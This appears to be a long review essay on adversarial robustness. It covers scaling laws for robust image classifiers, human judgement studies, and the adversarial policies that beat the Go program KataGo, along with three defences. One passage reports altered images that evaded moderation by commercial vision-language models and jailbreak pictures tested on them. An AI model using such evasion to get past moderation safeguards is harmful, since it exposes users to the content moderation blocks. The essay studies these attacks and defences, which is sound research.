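A smaller study had reached a gloomier result a few months earlier. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the length of training and several other choices, then took the best result at each level of compute. The fitted curve was

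$$\text{robust accuracy}=50.86\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Using ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would gain 1.4 points. Electricity costs rise almost in proportion to the compute.

Bartoldson's law predicts a somewhat larger gain, 2.4 points for the first tenfold increase in compute, from a higher starting point. Data probably explains much of the difference. Debenedetti and colleagues used either no synthetic images or the same million every time, so their extra compute went into larger networks, stronger training attacks and more passes over the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues used theirs to train on new images. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that networks trained with synthetic data improved noticeably faster with compute than networks trained without it.

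Their exponent is also rough. Rounding alone means the gain at 60% accuracy could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, and they had no confidence intervals. They also could not reproduce one of the leading results of the time. With the same architecture and settings, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, and careful checks of their code did not explain the difference. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the gain either law predicts from ten times the compute.

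### Photographs that fool people too

A limit below 100% could mean that adversarial training is flawed, or that nobody could classify all the attacked images correctly. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own research team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked photographs that their best network got wrong. The three people also classified the original versions.

People correctly labeled about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong, 25 percentage points less than on the originals. If they also correctly labeled all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

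Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four graders gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 pictures invalid. Some no longer showed anything recognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of the wrong thing, and most graders made the same mistake as the network. For example, one picture of a horse now looked like a dog. The limit of 8 per colour value was meant to prevent such changes, but it evidently doesn't on 32-by-32 pictures.

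The benchmark therefore has a ceiling of around 90% to 93%, and a network that fails on the invalid pictures may be classifying them as people would. The same problem affects training, since the weaker attacks used there can also make a picture invalid. The network then learns to label something that looks like a dog as a horse.

Invalid images explain only part of the shortfall. Removing them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap between the two stays at about 17 points.

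The match between 90.46% for people and the scaling law's limit of about 90% with perfect data may not mean much. The first number comes from only three colleagues at one laboratory, and the second depends on the choice of curve. AutoAttack also made these pictures to fool the network, and an attack aimed at a particular person might fool that person more often. The ceiling may also move. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which pictures made against robust networks fooled people more easily than pictures made against ordinary ones, so better defences could lead to more invalid pictures.

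### The leaderboard since 2024

Bartoldson's network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The one apparent improvement was MeanSparse, a filter that suppresses small variations in the signals inside an already trained network. With the filter, Bartoldson's network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter cut this to 73.10%, below the network's score without it. The drop was larger on another network, from 72.08% to 68.94%; that network scored 71.07% without the filter.

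On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, RobustBench's best entry has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

The standstill on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the steep resource requirements in the table but doesn't confirm them. It could also reflect fewer leaderboard submissions, since much of the field had turned to language models by 2024.

Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On the CIFAR-10 test described here, the robust networks' clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so they make over twelve times as many mistakes on unattacked photographs. Scale has at least reduced this loss of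 accuracy, since Bartoldson's network is far ahead of Mądry's on both clean and robust accuracy.

### Larger pictures and larger models

The most encouraging evidence for scale comes from ImageNet, whose photographs are bigger and fall into 1,000 classes. Attacks on ImageNet are usually allowed to change each colour value by up to 4, rather than 8, so the scores aren't comparable with those on CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks with up to about a billion parameters, using DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on pictures shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with only two attack steps, and finished with a short period at higher resolution. Their largest network reached 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy. The paper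 reports an improvement of 11.4 points over the previous record.

A jump that large in one paper suggests that scaling still works. ImageNet researchers had mostly trained on about a million photographs, so a lot of easy improvement was probably still available, as it was on CIFAR-10 before synthetic data. Network size alone helped little, however, since the next-largest network was trained on the same data and scored 69.8%, only 1.2 points less. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to a network's design, such as how its first layers process the picture, significantly affected robustness. Bubeck and Sellke's guess that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters remains untested, because even the largest of these networks is ten times too small.

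All these networks were trained against attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of scale mostly without such training. They tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, on photographs altered with overlaid coloured patterns, blur, noise, changes of artistic style and the like. Ten times the training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 points lower, and ten times the parameters with a rate about 13 points lower. These effects overlap, since the larger models tended to have more data. The choice of data also mattered. The best model, DINOv2, was trained on a carefully selected collection and slightly outperformed models trained on 155 times as many pictures.

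These are useful results about unusual pictures, but nobody searched for the alteration that would lower each model's accuracy most. In that respect the threat model is much weaker than AutoAttack's, though the changes are far more visible. Six people who took a simplified ten-class version of the test scored above 93% even with the heaviest pattern, which most of the models handled badly.

### Vision-language models

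Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text and include the largest models trained on images, can still be fooled when an attacker searches for pictures that mislead them. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) altered harmful pictures and asked commercial models to flag them, as a moderation system would. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attacker had no access to either model's internals. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all described the same altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants. These examples are hand-picked, but they show that one altered picture can still fool several networks, as Szegedy observed, even when the models are vastly bigger than AlexNet.

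Some attacks fail to carry over to other models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) built jailbreak pictures on an open model with 7 billion parameters and tried them on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and Claude's rate fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this to the difference in size between the open model and its targets. That may be right, but making a model break its rules is also a different and perhaps harder goal than making it misread a picture. The later results on moderation show that a target's size alone does not protect it.

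Adversarial training also helps vision-language models, if it starts early enough. These models usually process pictures through a separate encoder such as CLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, replaced CLIP with the encoders from the large ImageNet project and trained the whole model around them. Under strong attacks, accuracy at answering questions about pictures was 11.7 points higher than with earlier hardened versions of CLIP. When they instead applied adversarial training to a model with an ordinary encoder, it got worse on both clean and attacked pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that "scale alone is not sufficient". The useful encoders had been adversarially trained on web-scale sets of captioned pictures, while those adversarially trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs transferred poorly.

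They also found that randomly distorting each picture before an ordinary model processes it is a defence that takes little compute. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models. However, the attacker in that test did not know about the distortions, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra inference compute can also help against image attacks if training has prepared the model to use it.

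### Robust networks and human judgement

Bartoldson's deceptive pictures fool both robust networks and people, which is some evidence that a network that withstands small changes has learned to see objects roughly as people do. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this idea with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

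Researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. One might be sure that a picture showed a lion, for example, and the other that it showed a race car. An automatic search adjusted the generator's inputs to make the disagreement as strong as possible. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

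On pictures designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority answer among the other people predicted an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers did no better than chance. The design of the pictures did not force this result, because a classifier that matched human judgement would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored lower.

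Searching for pictures on which a classifier disagrees with people shows that classifier at its worst, so Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. The ceiling, set by how well the majority answer predicts each person's answer, was 85.9% to 88.1%. The classifiers therefore share some, but not all, of their misjudgements.

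All of this is consistent with the classifiers' robustness scores. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same for images within a small distance of real photographs. The generated pictures lie outside that range, where the training doesn't directly constrain the network's answers. An attacker who can change colour values by more than 4 steps can also use images outside that range.

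Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a classifier's agreement with people and its size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy. The estimated correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.15. With only 17 classifiers, all from the upper part of the leaderboard, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation, though a strong one should have been visible.

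## How a weak Go program beats a superhuman one

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. At a superhuman setting, it lost 973 of 1,000 games to an adversary that plays like a beginner. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since Go programs learn by playing an opponent that is always trying to beat them. Go also avoids two problems with image tests, where researchers have to limit how much an attacker may change a picture and, even then, some altered pictures no longer show the original object. In Go, the attacker plays legal moves and the final score determines who won.

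### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The game ends when both pass in succession, and each player then scores the points they occupy or surround.

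David Wu released KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, called the policy, and an estimate of the chance of winning, called the value. Before choosing a move, KataGo usually searches ahead, using the policy to select which continuations to explore and the value to evaluate the resulting positions. Each position it examines is called a visit. KataGo learns by playing against itself, called self-play, and then adjusting the network to predict the moves that its search favored and the side that won.

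Self-play resembles adversarial training in which the program is its own attacker. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play has no such guarantee, but it should at least remove any weakness that KataGo can easily exploit when playing itself. By the time of the attack, KataGo had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip.

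### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained the adversary only on games against it. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary's network started with random weights and needed about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's did to assess a position.

They also changed how the adversary searches. On its own turn at a position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

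$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

$\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the probability the policy assigns to $c$, and $S$ is the number of positions the search has examined from a given point onwards. The first term favours moves that look good, and the second favours moves the search has hardly explored. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

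When an ordinary Go program searches ahead, it models its opponent as a copy of itself with the opposite goal. At its opponent's turns, the adversary instead runs KataGo's network on the position and samples a reply from KataGo's move probabilities. It can therefore choose a move that would lose against sound play if KataGo tends to answer that move badly.

This method predicts how KataGo would play without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search for each of its simulated turns, but that multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo uses. Wang and colleagues mostly used the version without this search.

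An adversary with random settings would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little. It therefore started against old, weak versions, which KataGo's developers keep online, and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. For the second of the two attacks below, training then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

### The pass attack

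The first adversary took 20.4 V100-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, most of which KataGo controls. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules in use, an area that still contains stones of both colours counts as neither player's territory, so the corner is enough to win.

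In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points. It was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

This attack exploits a scoring rule and reveals little about how well KataGo fights or defends its stones. Two people would agree that the scattered stones were dead, remove them before counting, and declare KataGo the winner. But KataGo did fail at the game it was playing, because it could have won by playing on. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and no other set of rules was more common in its training. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents.

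The weakness also disappeared with a little more search. At eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15.3% of games to the adversary's usual search. Against the more accurate search, it lost 87.8% at eight visits and 8% at 16, and by 32 the adversary could no longer win. Extra training had already removed cruder faults of this kind. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random legal moves. The newer one lost a little under half its games as Black to the best of several scripted attacks, and none of the scripts worked well when it used four or more visits.

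Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its secure territory, meaning territory it would keep even if it passed on every turn. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The patch made KataGo slightly weaker. The patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass, but the patched KataGo often couldn't pass. Another adversary learned to beat the patched version by setting up these standoffs, though it lost to the original KataGo.

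### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, the new adversary learned to win by capturing stones. It starts a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo put its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. It could have saved its ring of stones until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might have found. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of such a game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

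The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have a margin of error of 11 or 12 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Both are clearly below 97.3%.

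Training this adversary took 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, although it played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training. The games took so much computation because KataGo searched heavily in the later ones. A version from partway through training, which had used 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The attack tends to either succeed or fail completely, because the adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows ten games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

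### Why more search is only partial protection

With unlimited search, KataGo could follow every line to the end of the game and never make a mistake. In practice, it stops after a limited number of moves and relies on the network's estimate of the position it has reached. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search can't correct the error until it gets close to the capture.

Within those limits, more search does help. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. This is better evidence that search helps than the adversary's falling win rates in the table. The adversary's search models KataGo as playing without search, so it predicts KataGo's moves less accurately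 as KataGo searches more. The adversary may therefore win less often even if KataGo evaluates rings no better.

The adversary partly adapted to search by setting deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins against KataGo at a low search setting with 25 wins at ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 moves before it in the second. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had gone wrong with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

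Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. That is about 17,000 times as many visits as the adversary used, and KataGo runs them on a much larger network. KataGo's user needs this compute for every move of every game, while the attacker trains the adversary only once. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, which suggests that its wins don't depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

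### An adversary that loses to amateurs

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary. This relation is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. A member of the team who was a novice at Go beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games over a month on KGS, a public Go server, and was ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

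These human games put the adversary at a slight disadvantage, because its search assumed its opponents would move like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a more accurate model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary's skill carried over poorly even to some other versions of KataGo.

Non-transitivity matters because an attacker could beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program, and that win would not be evidence about KataGo's robustness. An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to beginners must be winning by some means other than being better at Go. Earlier research had argued that in real games like Go, non-transitive loops become rarer as the players improve, which would have made top programs safe from weak opponents.

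KataGo may have become easier to trap as it got stronger at Go. Partway through training, the adversary began to win consistently against strong KataGo networks playing without search, while its results against a very early, weak network got worse. The weak network seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, a habit the stronger networks had learned to avoid. Some of these moves happened to save the group under attack, but the team's expert saw no sign that the weak network had detected the threat.

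### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it against two other programs at settings they believed to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

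The weakness is more widespread than these win rates suggest. Wu set up test positions by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three badly misjudged rings. Separately, Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could not establish how strong the copy was, and their estimates range from about the level of the world's 300th-best player to slightly superhuman.

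Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available there at the time. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero too, when each was using 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several leading programs.

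Pelrine's wins show that the adversary had found a general strategy, because a memorised sequence of moves would have stopped working as soon as an opponent replied differently. The wins also show that an attacker can develop a strategy against a program they can inspect and then use it against one they can't.

### Is KataGo really superhuman?

A participant in the online discussion that Wu joined argued that perhaps nobody should call KataGo superhuman if a person can beat it, because the result of a game matters regardless of where the winner's knowledge came from. Others replied that the knowledge came from a very large computer search. Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "superhuman". The factual question is whether a person could also beat KataGo by playing Go well, which would make the attack less surprising.

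Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At 512 visits, they put its rating more than 600 points above that of the best human player. They started from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and used games between programs to work out KataGo's rating. This assumes that strength is transitive, which their attack calls into question, so games against a top player are better evidence.

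Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. The conditions favoured Shin. He received two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second by 4.5 points, reportedly the first time a professional had beaten KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

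Shin started 17 points ahead and won by 4.5, so he lost about 12.5 points of his advantage during the game. In the third game he lost about 5.5. By this measure, KataGo outplayed him in all three games. The measure is rough, because a player who is ahead often gives up points to make a win safer, but it suggests that KataGo would still be the favourite on even terms. Even so, two stones and extra time are enough to overcome its lead over the best human.

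Shin's approach was also very different from the cyclic attack. In the second game, he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. According to the Chinese report, human players who want to keep a handicap lead against AI do best to avoid fights. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, provoked a fight after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, and won. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks those earlier wins.

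The Shin match weakens the claim that KataGo is far beyond any human, but it doesn't explain the attack. A program that the world's best player needs a handicap to beat should not lose to a beginner-level adversary.

### Why rings confuse the network

Wu thinks KataGo has learned a way of counting liberties that doesn't work on rings. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points on the board. To count a large group's liberties, the network has to pass information along the group from point to point over many layers. A simple method is for each point to take the total from its neighbour on one side, add any liberties of its own, and pass the result on.

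This method gives the right answer if the group has ends. In a ring, the total comes back to where it started, and the network adds the same liberties again. The network might then count ten or fifteen liberties in a ring that has only five. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector (*Ars Technica article about go*), compared the method to walking along a group and counting eyes or liberties until every path ends, which never happens in a ring.

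Wu estimates that large rings that aren't safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. A counting method that ignores them is therefore almost always right, so self-play does little to teach the network a harder one. In this respect, the method resembles the fragile features that image classifiers learn. Wu had noticed a couple of years earlier that Go programs misjudged rings. The new discovery was that an opponent could create rings on purpose, game after game.

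This is still a hypothesis, and Wu said he was more than 70% confident in its general outline. His main evidence comes from editing positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded. It did not depend on whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Ordinary code already supplies KataGo's network with some liberty counts, which should make miscounting harder, but judging whether a group will survive takes more than knowing its current number of liberties.

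To look for the cause inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared positions that contained a ring with almost identical ones in which they had broken the ring by moving or recolouring a stone or two. The change barely affected the score or the safety of any group, but in several cases it drastically changed KataGo's evaluation. The network's internal signals were similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, which each hold one signal per point on the board, differed across the whole board. When they changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, those channels showed no unusual difference.

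The same channels also changed after KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions. This fits Wu's explanation, since the network evidently responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts around the ring repeatedly. Some other mistake about rings could produce the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues examined only a few positions. They also warn that the error may begin in an earlier layer. If Wu is right that convolution is part of the cause, a network that can relate distant points directly might avoid the problem, but he said he had no idea whether it would.

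## Three attempts to make Go programs robust

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions modelled on the cyclic attack. Even this small share gave the network many more large rings to learn from than ordinary self-play did. Go players then found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added them.

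The original adversary won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits but eventually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired KataGo of May 2023, and it won 47% of games at the same setting. The repair had stopped the original attack but gave much weaker protection against an adversary trained to beat the repaired program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more thorough defence would do better. Most of them had worked on the original attack. They expected Go to be one of the easier domains to make robust, partly because playing well doesn't conflict with playing safely. They also knew which attack to defend against, and people can teach a novice to avoid it.

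"Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?" tests three defences: the continuing repairs to KataGo, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different kind of network. By its standards, a robust program should not lose through mistakes that a person would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of compute to train an adversary that beats it, and the program should be able to correct its errors by searching more. Each defence faced new adversaries, which were trained with the method of Wang and colleagues and given 600 visits per move.

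### Hand-made positions

By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the May network. Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary against this version, starting from a copy of the original adversary saved before it had discovered rings, in the hope that the new one would find a different attack. The new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, far above the 64 visits at which they estimate this KataGo becomes superhuman.

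Its strategy is the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and the adversary captures them with a single stone. KataGo then needs to recapture that stone, but the superko rule forbids the move because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change the network's raw outputs in these positions. He suspects that the network overgeneralised, because similar shapes turn up fairly often in real games and the rule almost never matters there. The danger is only two or three moves away, so search finds it more easily than it finds a doomed ring. The adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

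Training for a second new adversary started from the one that had beaten the May network. The new adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It used a ring again, and almost every time it built the same shape inside. Tseng and colleagues suspect that its attack was narrower because the repair had left fewer positions to exploit.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

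Pelrine also reproduced these attacks by hand against the December network. The narrow ring attack took more than 20 attempts to work at 512 visits. The large ring attack worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's repair depended on someone else finding each new attack. Iterated adversarial training automates the process by alternating between training a victim and training an adversary. Tseng and colleagues began with the original cyclic adversary and the unrepaired KataGo network of June 2022.

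In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to stay strong at ordinary Go. Once its win rate stopped improving, Tseng and colleagues froze the victim and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen search setting or used up its budget. They ran nine rounds. The victim's training data included games from all earlier rounds, which probably helped it keep beating the earlier adversaries.

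Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. It rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs can beat the adversary's strategy.

No victim trained against the ninth adversary, so its results show how well the defence works against a new attack. It beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. However, it had trained against every intermediate victim, an advantage that an outside attacker might lack.

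Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against only the final victim. Both learned new versions of the cyclic attack. One leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture. The victim ignores them and makes a connecting move that lets the adversary capture the whole ring. The other begins the game by passing several times. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

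Without any search, these two adversaries and the gift adversary still won between 13% and 29% of games against victims using 512 visits, so the adversaries weren't winning at the lower setting just because they searched slightly more than the victim.

The low win rates at 4,096 visits are the most encouraging result for the defence, but they may not last. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred V100-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so a plateau in training is weak evidence that no attack exists. The ninth adversary had already shown that an attack does exist. Three intermediate victims also looked robust because their own adversaries had stopped improving, but the ninth adversary later beat all three.

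The final victim had also become weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo, a gap of about 107 rating points, though it is still superhuman at that setting. Practice against a strange opponent takes up training that could have gone into normal play, but nothing in the rules of Go makes this loss of strength unavoidable.

### A transformer in place of convolutions

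Wu had suggested that rings confuse KataGo partly because it uses convolution. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch to any other within one layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 V100-days. They estimated that at 65,536 visits it was about as strong as the best humans or slightly stronger. It won two of three games against professionals.

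The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, but it is too weak to have won any of them through good play. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out by hand.

*Adversarial policies in Go* concludes that this rules out convolution as the root cause. The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but convolution might still make it worse. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way, and it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. Both networks grew more vulnerable as they grew stronger.

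The transformer had only 16 layers, and a deeper one might do better. But the adversary still won on 13-by-13 boards, where a lack of depth should matter less because information has less distance to travel. On an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues set up a ring position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

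### What an attack costs, and compared with what

The table gives the win rates that Tseng and colleagues report for adversaries trained against each defence. A dash means they give no exact figure. The last two columns show the adversary's training compute as a share of the victim's, first including training inherited from earlier adversaries and then counting only the new training.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | All compute | New compute |
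|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | – | 47% | – | 13% | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Loose stones | 81% | 4% | – | 5% | 4% |
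| After nine rounds | Early passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% | 0.7% |
| Transformer | Original, trained further | – | – | 78% | 467% | 73% |

Most of these percentages are small, which suggests that attackers are well ahead. But the nine-round experiment also produced a ratio that points the other way. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 V100-days and training the victims took 282:

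$$\frac{\text{ninth adversary, in total}}{\text{final victim, in total}}=\frac{7{,}337}{28{,}296}\approx 26\%\qquad\qquad\frac{\text{nine rounds of attack}}{\text{nine rounds of defence}}=\frac{5{,}114}{282}\approx 18$$

Both ratios are correct, but their denominators measure different things. Of the final victim's 28,296 V100-days, 21,681 went into training KataGo before the experiment began. Its developers would have needed that compute even if nobody had attacked the program. Including it in the denominator shows that an attacker can beat a program with less compute than it took to make the program strong, but reveals little about how much compute the defence took. The percentage also shrinks whenever KataGo trains for longer, whether or not the attack gets easier.

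The percentage can also change with the estimate of the victim's compute. Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute. Tseng and colleagues used the same figure for the attack's compute but a fuller estimate of the compute used to train the same KataGo network, and got 10%.

The factor of 18 has a narrower denominator, which counts only the compute used to train victims on known attacks. An average round took 31 V100-days of defence and 568 of attack, so repairing a known weakness takes much less compute than finding a new one. If attackers publish their games, the defender can train on them without having to find the attack, as Wu did with the gift attack.

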